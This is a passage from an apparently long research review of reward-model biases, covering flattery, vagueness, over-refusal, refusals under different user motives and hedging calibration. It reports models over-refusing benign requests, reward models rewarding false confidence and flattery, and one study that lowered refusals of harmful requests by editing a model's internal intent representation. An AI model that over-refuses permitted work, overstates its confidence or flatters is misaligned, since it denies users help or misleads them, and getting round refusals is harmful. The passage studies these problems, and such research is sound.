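Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the preferences with counterfactual data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of existing examples. They took training pairs in which neither reply had the trait, had GPT-4o add the trait to the rejected reply, and kept the original winner. Fine-tuning on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per trait reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5% and narrowed the average gap between the models' skew and the human skew from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

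The averages hide large differences between traits. All figures below are changes in percentage points.

| Trait | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

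Only vagueness and jargon clearly improved, and they are traits for which a blanket penalty was likely to score well on the test. To test vagueness, the team chose research questions because a preference for vague answers to them "would represent a clear flaw". To test flattery, they generated queries that push an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. The test includes no requests for a quick overview, where breadth might be better than depth, and it doesn't separate users who are right from users who are wrong.

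The added labels push in one direction too. If a trait wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons, its best fixed weight is ln(600/400) = +0.41. Adding 500 pairs in which it always loses changes the weight to ln(600/900) = −0.41 for every prompt. The real effect is probably weaker, because the winners in the added pairs were already the better replies and their quality can account for part of the result. But for length, flattery and vagueness the fine-tuning data consisted entirely of such pairs, and for lists and jargon the team added only 250 ordinary examples. The labelling instructions included questions about whether a query called for a list or was technical, but the published recipe doesn't use the answers. It selects pairs only by whether the replies have the trait.

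Did the repair, then, just replace one fixed weight with another? The jargon figures suggest that it did. A rule that always rejected jargon would have disagreed with people on 20.9% of pairs, since that is how often people wanted it. The repaired models disagreed on about a third or more. In a further experiment the team trained against length, jargon and vagueness together, which brought the skew for jargon down to about 23%, close to the human figure. If models and people had picked the jargon version independently at those two rates, they would have disagreed on

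0.23 × 0.791 + 0.209 × 0.77 = 0.34

of the pairs. The reported results imply actual disagreement of about 35% or more. Before the repair, the same calculation gives 49%, and actual disagreement was just over 50%. The models seem to have learned how often people want jargon without learning when they want it. Noise in the human votes could hide some real sensitivity to context, so this is suggestive evidence only.

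### Evidence of over-correction

Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both increases to over-correction, because the training reduced the models' preference for lists, which had matched people's, and for flattery, which was already weaker than people's. The intervals in the table include zero, so neither increase is well established.

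The case is stronger for length. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) divided their test pairs by whether raters had preferred the longer reply. An ordinary reward model erred on 19% of the pairs where raters preferred the longer reply and 64% of the other pairs. Two standard corrections for length lowered the error rate on the other pairs to between 37% and 39%, but raised it to between 44% and 45% on the pairs where raters preferred the longer reply. Overall accuracy fell from 62.2% to 59.1% with one method and 57.9% with the other.

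Their own method gives each reply a quality score q and a length score l, and computes from the prompt a weight g that says how much length should count:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + g(x) · l(x, y).

The product g·l serves the same purpose as the interaction term in the hedging example. The two error rates were 30% and 47%, and accuracy was 63.2%. That accuracy is only one point higher than with no correction, but four or five points higher than when applying the same correction to every prompt.

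Over-correction also appears in more recent reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested several models whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity. On school mathematics problems, these models were more likely to rank a wrong answer above a correct one when the correct one was wordy. The team also tried deleting "agreement" from the models' internal representations, but could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without making the models worse in some other way, such as agreeing less with users who were right.

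Penalizing one trait can make others worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a reward that subtracted points for every token (a word or piece of a word). Replies shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, the same training changed neither confidence nor accuracy. They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of replies can reliably distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the problem elsewhere, because the outcome depends on what the policy writes after training. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed came with enough evidence to tell which had happened. The *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* experiments tested only the reward model, and RewardBench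 is a fixed set of replies, so the stable RewardBench scores don't show that the repair is harmless.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a gentler form of augmentation, which pairs two answers with a query that neither addresses and labels the result a tie. If one answer has bullet points, the reward model learns that they add no reward when the content is irrelevant, but not that they are bad. To learn when a list is wanted, it still needs examples in which the answer with a list is preferred.

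### Letting the data suggest the traits

The rewriting test can examine only traits that somebody has thought of. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) look for traits in the preference data itself. They turn each reply into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one reply's embedding from the other's in each pair. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using only about four for any one pair. Because so few are active at once, each feature tends to capture a difference that recurs across many pairs, such as lists versus paragraphs. The feature's sign shows which reply has more of the trait.

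The features start out as unnamed numbers. To name one, a language model reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the replies. A second model uses only that description to label 300 other pairs, and the team keeps the description if the labels correlate with the feature's values. Finally, a logistic regression relates each feature to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

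where z is the value of the feature and ℓ is the difference in word count. The coefficient β measures how strongly the trait goes with winning once length is accounted for. Unlike the double rewrite, this gives an association, and the trait need not be what the raters were responding to.

The method gives each feature one weight per dataset, whatever the prompt, so it also shows how well fixed weights can predict preferences. In votes from LMArena, a public site where visitors choose between two chatbots' replies, the features recovered 93% of a trained reward model's advantage over guessing. In HH-RLHF they recovered only 30%. Overly coarse features may explain some of that gap, but one would also expect a gap in a dataset where the value of refusing depends on the request.

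Movva and colleagues had a language model mark which reply showed more of each trait in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Several traits were favored in some datasets and disfavored in others. Informal or joking replies tended to win on Reddit but lose in HH-RLHF and in PRISM, a dataset of conversations that often concern contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. The Reddit labels come from upvotes on people's comments, and a crowd may upvote a joke that would annoy someone who had asked an assistant for help. Replies that hedged by stating uncertainty tended to lose in HH-RLHF. A reward model trained on a mixture of these datasets gets contradictory training signals unless it can infer the intended audience from the prompt.

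What a reward model learns depends on the replies being compared as well as the audience. In Community Alignment, a dataset whose raters compared replies written to express different values, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a reply's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. The examples suggest that raters rejected these mentions because they were irrelevant. When a user asks for stylish outfits for a formal event, for instance, the losing reply opens by saying that sustainability should come first. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation, since about three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. But a reward model trained on these comparisons could easily learn to mark down sustainability even when the question is about sustainability.

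### Relabelling the votes against refusals

Refusing had the strongest effect in the Arena votes, lowering a reply's chance of winning by 31 points. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. Movva and colleagues read the Arena pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature and found mostly toxic requests that one model had declined and the other had fulfilled, and voters nearly always chose the reply that fulfilled the request.

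A reward model trained on these votes scored 8.9% on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. The team then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained again. The safety score rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on the rest of the benchmark. The same reversal changed the Arena ratings of 16 of 30 chatbots by at least 50 points, so the votes against refusals had been affecting the public rankings too.

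Reversing labels is more selective than adding a trait to losing replies, because it leaves most labels unchanged, including those on most ordinary requests. But every reversed label favours the refusal, and the team reports no separate result for safe requests that merely sound dangerous. It is also not always clear that the voters were wrong. In one example, the voter preferred a mock interview with a plane-crash survivor who had evidently eaten the other passengers over a refusal to write it, as many readers of dark comedy would have.

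## Refusing the same request from different people

Someone who asks how to recover deleted messages from a phone may be helping a relative who erased family photos, or may want to expose another person's private conversations. The request is the same, but only the first person should get help. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, used questions like this to measure how much revealing the user's motive changes people's ratings of a reply and reward models' scores for it. Most of the reward models' scores changed a great deal. The people, who rated replies from the user's point of view, changed their ratings only slightly and still preferred a full answer when the user meant harm.

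### One question, two motives

The team had GPT-4o write neutral questions, each with a benign and a malicious motive, in four areas: dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. Six people then judged each motive, and the team kept a question only if at least five agreed on both labels. The team kept 45 of the 280 questions and used 20 of those in the user study. In one of these, someone asks how vaccines work, and the person is either a medical student or someone drafting a speech that falsely calls vaccines harmful.

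GPT-4o also wrote five replies to each question: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection (which declines but offers something related), partial compliance and a full answer. Partial compliance discusses the topic in general terms and leaves out anything specific enough to act on, without saying so.

Each of the 480 participants used four simulated chatbots, one per area, and asked each chatbot one benign and one malicious question, for a total of 3,840 replies. One group received full answers to the benign questions and the four kinds of refusal to the malicious ones, while the other group received the reverse. Participants rated each reply they received on seven-point scales for qualities such as satisfaction and ethical appropriateness.

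Averaged over both motives, a flat refusal scored 3.45 points below a full answer on satisfaction, and partial compliance scored 1.41 points below. For ethical appropriateness the gaps were 2.36 and 0.62. On every scale, partial compliance had less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal. One can also recover approximate averages for each motive from the published regression coefficients, assuming that the two groups were the same size:

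| Reply | Satisfaction, benign motive | Satisfaction, malicious motive | Appropriateness, benign motive | Appropriateness, malicious motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.7 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Refusal with reasons | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Flat refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

The user's motive had a small effect. People rated a flat refusal about one point more appropriate when the user meant harm, and a full answer slightly less appropriate. These changes nearly cancel in the overall average, which helps explain why motive by itself accounted for only 0.04% of the variation in appropriateness. Whatever the motive, people rated the full answer most appropriate, partial compliance second and the flat refusal last.

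Zheng and colleagues conclude instead that people with malicious motives reacted worse to refusals than people with benign ones. The averages suggest the opposite for flat refusals and refusals with reasons. They based their conclusion on a regression with a separate term for whether the reply suited the motive. But the motive and the reply together already determine that, so the individual coefficients have no clear meaning, although their sums do.

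### What the ratings can't settle

The participants were playing a role, and the researchers couldn't confirm that they kept to it. Someone briefly pretending to be a blackmailer has no real victim to think about, and the rating scales mostly measured the user's experience. The potential victims might have rated the full answers very differently.

The full answers were also fairly harmless, because Zheng and colleagues kept the questions neutral and screened every reply for harmful content. A truthful explanation of how vaccines work is of little use to someone who wants to lie about them, so a participant could reasonably find it appropriate under either motive. The study is therefore weak evidence about requests where the answer itself is dangerous.

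The case for partial compliance also depends on the study's format. Each participant saw one prepared reply to each question and couldn't follow up. In a real conversation, a user who gets a vague answer will often ask again, and may be more annoyed by a second vague answer than by an honest refusal. Participants rated partial compliance about as transparent as a refusal with reasons (4.4 against 4.3), even though it hides the fact that something was left out. All the participants lived in the United States, and people elsewhere may feel differently about being refused.

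### The reward models changed their ranking

The team then scored the five kinds of reply with five trained reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge. They ran each question with no motive, the benign motive and the malicious one. Most of the models changed their scores substantially when the motive was malicious. On the neutral questions, the preferred replies changed from full and partial compliance to flat refusals and refusals with reasons.

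The reward models' rankings differed more on 440 requests from CASE-Bench, a dataset of requests that sound harmful but are harmless in some settings. Two reward models ranked the full answer first whatever the user's motive, while others ranked it lower. Across both sets of questions, the reward models often ranked partial compliance lowest among the forms of refusal, although people liked it best. Training a policy on such scores would do little to encourage partial compliance, and the nine language models that the team tested rarely used it.

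Much of these reward models' difficulty when they see only the question comes from hidden context, since they can use a motive if the prompt states it. But the test was easy. A typical malicious motive was to hack into corporate networks, and a model could pass by reacting to the word "hack", regardless of how much the answer would help the attack.

The participants' ratings couldn't have taught the models this reversal, because a reward model trained on them would learn to favour the full answer under both motives, even with the motive in its input. For requests where the answer does harm, those ratings would be biased labels, much like the Arena votes against refusals. A developer who learns from users' reactions therefore needs another way to judge whether a refusal was justified. *WildReward* (2026), which trains a reward model on real conversations, uses a language model to sort refusals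 into justified and false ones, but that language model isn't given the user's motive.

Users seldom state a motive, and those who mean harm can invent a good one. Language models nevertheless seem to infer the user's intent. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers edited a model's internal representation of that intent, moving it from adversarial towards benign. The model's refusal rate on the same harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%.

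### Pairing safe requests with unsafe ones

Over-refusal means declining a request that is safe to answer. Most tests of it use requests whose wording makes them safe, so the question of motive doesn't arise. XSTest contains 250 handwritten prompts of this kind in ten categories, and *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first benchmark devoted to over-refusal. One XSTest prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Llama 2 declined to help harm "any living being, including a Python process".

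XSTest also includes unsafe prompts with a similar structure. A model that refuses everything passes all the unsafe prompts but fails all the safe ones, and a model that reacts only to the word "kill" can't do well on both. In 2024, RewardBench applied the same idea to reward models, which should score the refusal higher than the answer when the request is unsafe and lower when it only looks unsafe.

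OR-Bench, a later benchmark with 80,000 prompts, suggested a trade-off, since the safer of the 32 models it tested tended to over-refuse more. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open-weight models on four benchmarks, measuring how often each refused safe prompts and gave harmful replies to unsafe ones. They found almost no correlation between the two rates (−0.03). On OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of safe prompts and gave harmful replies to 0.3% of unsafe ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.3% and gave harmful replies to 29.7%. The difference between these two models fits a trade-off, but Qwen-2.5-7B kept both rates below 1%.

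The near-zero correlation depends heavily on Airavata, a small model from India that refused 40.7% of the safe prompts and still gave harmful replies to 11.7% of the unsafe ones. Without it, the published OR-Bench rates give a correlation of roughly −0.4. A negative correlation is consistent with a trade-off, though with so few models it could be chance. The harmful-reply rates are also uncertain. Two language models used as judges agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal across models (a correlation of 0.99) but poorly on harmful compliance (0.36), mainly because they treated partial answers with disclaimers differently.

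Over-refusal doesn't affect all users equally, because a model may respond to the mention of a group as it does to the word "kill". Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of benign prompts that mentioned Jewish people, and that Llama-3-8B refused a message expressing pride in being Jewish. Another model, Airavata, gave harmful replies to 9% of prompts that attacked people with mental disabilities. The researchers suspect that safety datasets contain many examples of racial and religious abuse but too few about disability, though they couldn't inspect the training data.

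An unrelated benchmark with the same name as Weidener and colleagues' shows a clearer trade-off. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models decline to answer when the documents they are given are ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. The team started with questions that every frontier model in the study had answered correctly, then damaged the question or its source. Models were still expected to answer after slight damage, but to refuse after anything worse. Across more than 30 models, those that missed fewer refusals tended to refuse more answerable questions (correlation −0.78). GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but refused over 60% of the answerable questions.

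The two results are compatible. If models are about equally good at telling which requests to refuse and differ mainly in how cautious they are, those that miss fewer refusals will make more false ones, and the correlation will be strongly negative. If they also differ in how well they tell the requests apart, some will do well on both measures and others badly on both, which weakens the correlation. A model that gets better at telling requests apart can make fewer errors of both kinds, which more caution alone can't achieve. Preference training may help with this. Versions of the open OLMo-2 model trained with DPO chose the right kind of refusal more often than versions with supervised fine-tuning alone, at every size that Muhamed and colleagues tested.

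### How often current models over-refuse

In August 2026, Jordan sent prompts from ten public collections to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). The models refused so few of the safe prompts in the older over-refusal collections that these tests had little left to measure. Developers may have trained the models not to refuse such familiar prompts, so these low refusal rates are weak evidence of how the models treat less familiar requests.

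Models still differ widely on specialist requests. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. The prompts in each set describe the same task but use different target proteins, one from an ordinary human source, one from a serious pathogen, and one from an organism or toxin under the strictest controls. In May 2026, refusal rates across 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, although every model had the same instruction to act as a biology research assistant.

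A model's overall refusal rate is a poor guide to how well it distinguishes high-risk prompts from benign ones. Weidener and colleagues measured this ability with Youden's J, which is 1 if a model refuses every high-risk prompt and no benign ones, and 0 if it refuses both equally often. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.79, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Half of the 18 frontier models often gave hedged, partial help with the riskiest prompts, which a count of refusals doesn't show. Such replies resemble the partial compliance that people liked in the study by Zheng and colleagues, and safe-completion training encourages something similar.

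Some of these refusals come from separate classifiers rather than preference training. Developers use these classifiers to block some requests before the language model answers them. Nearly all the refusals from Anthropic's models in the biology test (99.8%) had the same reason code, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign of a few standard refusal templates rather than case-by-case judgement. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, but warns that Claude Fable 5.1's classifiers will continue to block some benign uses because the company chose a wide safety margin. When the earlier Fable 5 came out, the testing company Vals AI recorded a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. A biologist may therefore find the same product much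 more cautious than a novelist does.

The trade-off can also reappear between versions of a model. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on coding tests related to cybersecurity, but also refused legitimate requests more often.

### The refusal sentence and the reasons behind it

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, suspected that stock phrases are the reason examples of refusing harmful requests also teach a model to refuse safe ones. A typical safety example answers a harmful request with a sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", followed by reasons. They separated the stock phrase from the reasons and fine-tuned four small base models on different versions of the replies. Each version had 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, and only the wording of the safety replies changed.

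The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The safe prompts come from XSTest, and the harmful ones from two collections, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct.

| Content of the safety replies | Safe prompts answered | AdvBench requests answered | MaliciousInstruct requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then reasons | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Refusal sentence only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
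| Reasons only, naming the requested action | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Training on the reasons alone, without the refusal sentence, raised the share of safe prompts answered from 39% to 71%. The model trained the usual way refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the model trained on reasons alone gave instructions and warned that blowing up a house was illegal and dangerous. The model trained on reasons alone was slightly less safe on one of the collections of harmful prompts, but about as safe as the other on four tests with adversarial wording.

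A stock refusal fits every harmful request, so a model can learn when to give it from a crude cue. If nearly all the training requests that mention killing are harmful, the word predicts the refusal almost as well as the request's meaning does. The same problem arose in the hedging example, where "never hedge" fitted the data well because few questions were uncertain. A reason such as "counterfeiting money is illegal" has to match the request, so a model trained to give reasons is more likely to learn what the request is about.

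Two further experiments support this explanation. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of the reasons, the share of safe prompts answered fell from 71% to 44%. The phrase has nothing to do with refusing, so the drop seems to come from the fixed opening. Using 15 different refusal sentences instead of one raised the share only from 39% to 55%.

They also attached the refusal sentence only to training requests that contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the share of safe "shoot" questions answered fell from 88% to 72%, while answers to safe questions about drugs, killing and stealing hardly changed. The effect was less specific to the word for "money". Attaching the sentence to "money" requests lowered the share of safe money questions answered from 60% to 36%, but attaching it to requests containing any of the other four words also lowered that share, to 42%.

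These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't directly show what a reward model learns. But if a reward model scores stock refusals highly, the policy can probably learn the same shortcut. Bai and colleagues suspected something similar had happened with their early assistants, which were evasive.

One remedy is to change the reward on requests known to be safe. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a method that averages two scores on harmless prompts, one from a general reward model and one from a language-model judge that discourages refusal. This makes refusing everything less rewarding for the policy, but someone must first decide which prompts are harmless.

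### The same request in different words

If a refusal depends partly on surface cues, rephrasing a safe request may change the outcome. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built about 10,000 prompts by rewriting 2,000 seed requests while trying to preserve their intent. For each prompt that a model refused, they found the five most similar prompts it had accepted. They then calculated a confusion score from differences in how the model internally processed the refused and accepted prompts. A high score was meant to identify refusals inconsistent with how the model treated similar requests.

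Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts. By this measure, 41% of Mistral's refusals were severely inconsistent, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. That contrast is probably exaggerated, because the models' average confusion scores were much closer, at 0.74 and 0.67, and the cutoff for a severe case was 0.75, just above Mistral's average. The researchers also detected refusals from phrases such as "sorry" and "can't", which may appear in a helpful answer, and some of their rewrites may have changed the meaning of the prompt. The study does show that a model can accept one version of a request and refuse a close paraphrase, which an overall refusal rate doesn't show.

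The same model sometimes refuses a prompt on one attempt and not on another. Jordan took the prompts that the six current models had refused, excluded the plainly harmful ones, and sent each of the rest four more times to the model that had refused it. Each model was inconsistent on between 9 and 144 prompts. Two people who sent one of those prompts could have been treated differently purely by chance.

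## Hedging: penalised by raters, needed when the answer is uncertain

A hedge gives an answer but warns that it may be wrong. It is often easier to judge whether a hedge was needed than whether a refusal was, because many questions have answers that someone can check. Even so, developers have mostly relied on preference labels to teach hedging, and reward models trained on those labels tend to give lower scores to answers that express doubt, even when those answers are wrong. Scoring a model's confidence against the truth corrects much of this bias, at least for questions with known answers.

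### Caveats that inform and caveats that protect

Suppose a model adds "I'm not certain" to 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. A reader who sees the phrase should multiply the odds of an error by six. If the model adds the phrase to 95% of both, the reader learns nothing from it, though the developer can still point to it when something goes wrong. When every medical reply ends with advice to consult a professional, that advice mostly protects the developer in the same way.

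The two caveats can have identical wording. The difference between them is a pattern across many replies, which a rater comparing two replies to one prompt never sees.

Calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct, makes the pattern measurable. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten of them, and compute

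ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

Take 100 answers. The model states 90% confidence in 60 of them and gets 42 right, which is 70%. It states 50% confidence in the other 40 and gets 20 right. The first group is off by 20 points and the second is exact, so

ECE = 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

The same model could reduce its ECE to zero by stating 62% confidence in every answer, since it gets 62 of the 100 right. Like a blanket disclaimer, this wouldn't help a reader tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Researchers therefore often also report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The AUROC is 0.60 for the original confidence levels and 0.50, no better than guessing, for the uniform 62%.

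### Tracing overconfidence to human feedback

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families multiple-choice questions, using 49 different prompts. The models rarely indicated how confident they were unless the prompt asked them to. Across the prompts that asked for confidence, reasoning or both, 20% of replies expressed certainty and 14% hedged. Of the replies that expressed certainty, 47% were wrong, compared with 68% of the hedged replies, so the hedges did give some information about accuracy.

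To find where the overconfidence began, Zhou and colleagues compared models at different stages of training. Base models and models with only supervised fine-tuning hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and models trained with RLHF did the reverse. They then tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". The reward model gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedges −1.86.

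Finally, they examined four preference datasets used to train that reward model, including HH-RLHF. Raters chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text that expressed certainty. They also preferred plain text to text that expressed certainty, so they seem to have disliked doubt rather than favoured confidence.

These two measurements differ enormously in size. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 9% difference in how often raters choose the two kinds of text corresponds to a score gap of at most about 0.2. The reward model's gap between plain and hedged openings was 5.9, which would make the plain one win more than 99% of the time. Part of the explanation must be that the test fragments contained no answer, so the reward model was scoring text unlike most of what it had learned from. It may also have exaggerated a slight preference in the labels, as Bharadwaj and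 colleagues think happened with other traits. (Their finding that reward models like vague replies doesn't conflict with a dislike of hedging, because a vague reply can sound completely sure of itself.)

Zhou and colleagues call the raters biased against uncertainty, but the comparison of datasets can't fully establish that because it doesn't control for answer quality. Writers who hedge are probably wrong more often than those who don't, so even raters who cared only about correctness would choose hedged text less often.

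In a trivia game, participants decided whether to rely on an AI agent's answer or look it up. They relied on about 90% of answers that expressed certainty and nearly as large a share of plain answers, but looked up about 90% of hedged ones. Leaving out a hedge therefore has nearly the same effect on reliance as claiming to be sure.

Zhou and colleagues also ran 50-round versions with feedback after each answer. When five early answers were confidently wrong, participants made the right decision in 76% of the early rounds and only 86% of the later ones, although the agent was by then perfectly calibrated. When five early answers were hedged but right, participants made the right decision in 66% of the early rounds and 98% of the later ones. Each version had only 25 participants, so the exact figures are imprecise. The difference in later rounds suggests that too little hedging can do more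 lasting damage than too much.

### Reward models that pay for confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a more controlled test. They took pairs of replies from RewardBench, added a line to each reply stating a confidence from 0 to 10, and compared versions of the same reply that differed only in that number. For the replies that the benchmark marks as better, the reward model ArmoRM scored the high-confidence version higher in 2,884 cases and the low-confidence version higher in 89, which is reasonable. But it also favoured high confidence for the replies marked as worse, by 2,598 cases to 374.

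A confidence number attached to a reply could outweigh the reply's quality. Without these numbers, ArmoRM scored the worse reply higher in 8% of pairs. This rose to 59% when the worse reply had a high confidence number and the better one had a low number. A model trained with DPO showed the same tendency, but much more weakly.

The team's first repair, PPO-M, changes the reward model. (PPO, proximal policy optimisation, is the algorithm that then trains the policy.) Each training pair becomes four replies, with the chosen and rejected replies each appearing once with high confidence and once with low. Fine-tuning then minimises

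−ln σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − ln σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high)).

The repair makes the reward for confidence depend on the quality of the reply, another interaction term like the one in the first hedging example. The repair partly worked. The share of worse replies on which one reward model preferred high confidence fell from 94% to 38%, but the share for better replies also fell, from 97% to 64%.

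The second repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score. The program removes the confidence line, scores the bare reply as r̂, and keeps a running average, Δ, of recent scores. If s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5).

A reply that scores one point above average gains another point if the model claims full confidence and loses a point if it claims none. These adjustments are reversed for a reply that scores one point below average.

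Both repairs need only preference data, with no answer key, but they give a model little reason to say 60% when it is 60% sure. The PPO-C reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so the best policy is to claim full confidence whenever the model expects its reply to beat the average and none otherwise. PPO-M compares only high confidence scores with low ones. PPO-C also compares reward scores across prompts, although preference labels determine only the differences between replies to the same prompt. A reply may therefore beat the running average because of the question it answers.

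The main result comes from Llama-3-8B reasoning step by step on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. PPO-M lowered ECE by 6.44 points, from 0.255 to 0.191, and raised accuracy by 2.73 points, from 74.3% to 77.0%. These changes are relative to a model trained on the same prompts asking for confidence, but with the unrepaired reward model. The gains over ordinary PPO were slightly larger.

Some of the improvement in calibration comes from higher accuracy. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, average stated confidence fell only from about 99.8% to 96%, in a model that was right 77% of the time. PPO-C did better on this test, with an ECE of 0.155.

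These findings come from small models and from the systems of 2023 and 2024, but the preference has lasted. In 2026, Fein and colleagues tested five reward models: four near the top of RewardBench 2, and the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used. They put either "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" or "The answer is" in front of the same answer, so a difference in score could not be due to hedged answers being worse. All five models preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

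Fein and colleagues had more success removing the reward models' bias against hedging than their bias towards agreeing with mistaken users. They averaged the difference between a model's internal representations of hedged and direct answers, then subtracted that component before the model computed its score. Afterwards, every model tended to score the direct version higher on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, and the hedged version higher where it had ranked them wrongly. The models were apparently somewhat sensitive to their own uncertainty already, but a general penalty on hedging had masked this.

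### Making confidence answer to the truth

A more direct approach is to score answers against an answer key. Many developers already train models on questions with checkable answers, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This keeps raters' dislike of hedging out of the reward, but it doesn't encourage models to express uncertainty, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer based on knowledge.

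Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a term for confidence. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons, answers, discusses what might be wrong with its answer, and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = z − (q − z)².

The squared gap is the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to grade forecasts of rain. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. Its expected reward is

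p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The second term vanishes only when q equals p, so the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the chance of being right. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.09 at a stated confidence of 0.3, zero at 0, and −0.40 at 1. For an answer with a 90% chance, stating 0.3 earns 0.45 and stating 0.9 earns 0.81. The reward therefore favours hedging when the answer is uncertain and discourages it otherwise, without a separate rule about when to hedge.

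When the model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p², which rises with p, so it also has a reason to pick the answer most likely to be right. Some reasonable-looking alternatives fail to provide this incentive. If the reward contained only the Brier penalty, a model could earn the maximum by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence. The logarithmic score, another standard way to grade forecasts, has the same problem even with the correctness term added. An answer given with an honest confidence of 30% would earn 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence would earn 0.

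In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They also tested it on six question sets it had not been trained on, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

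| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other tasks | ECE on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, with a separate model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

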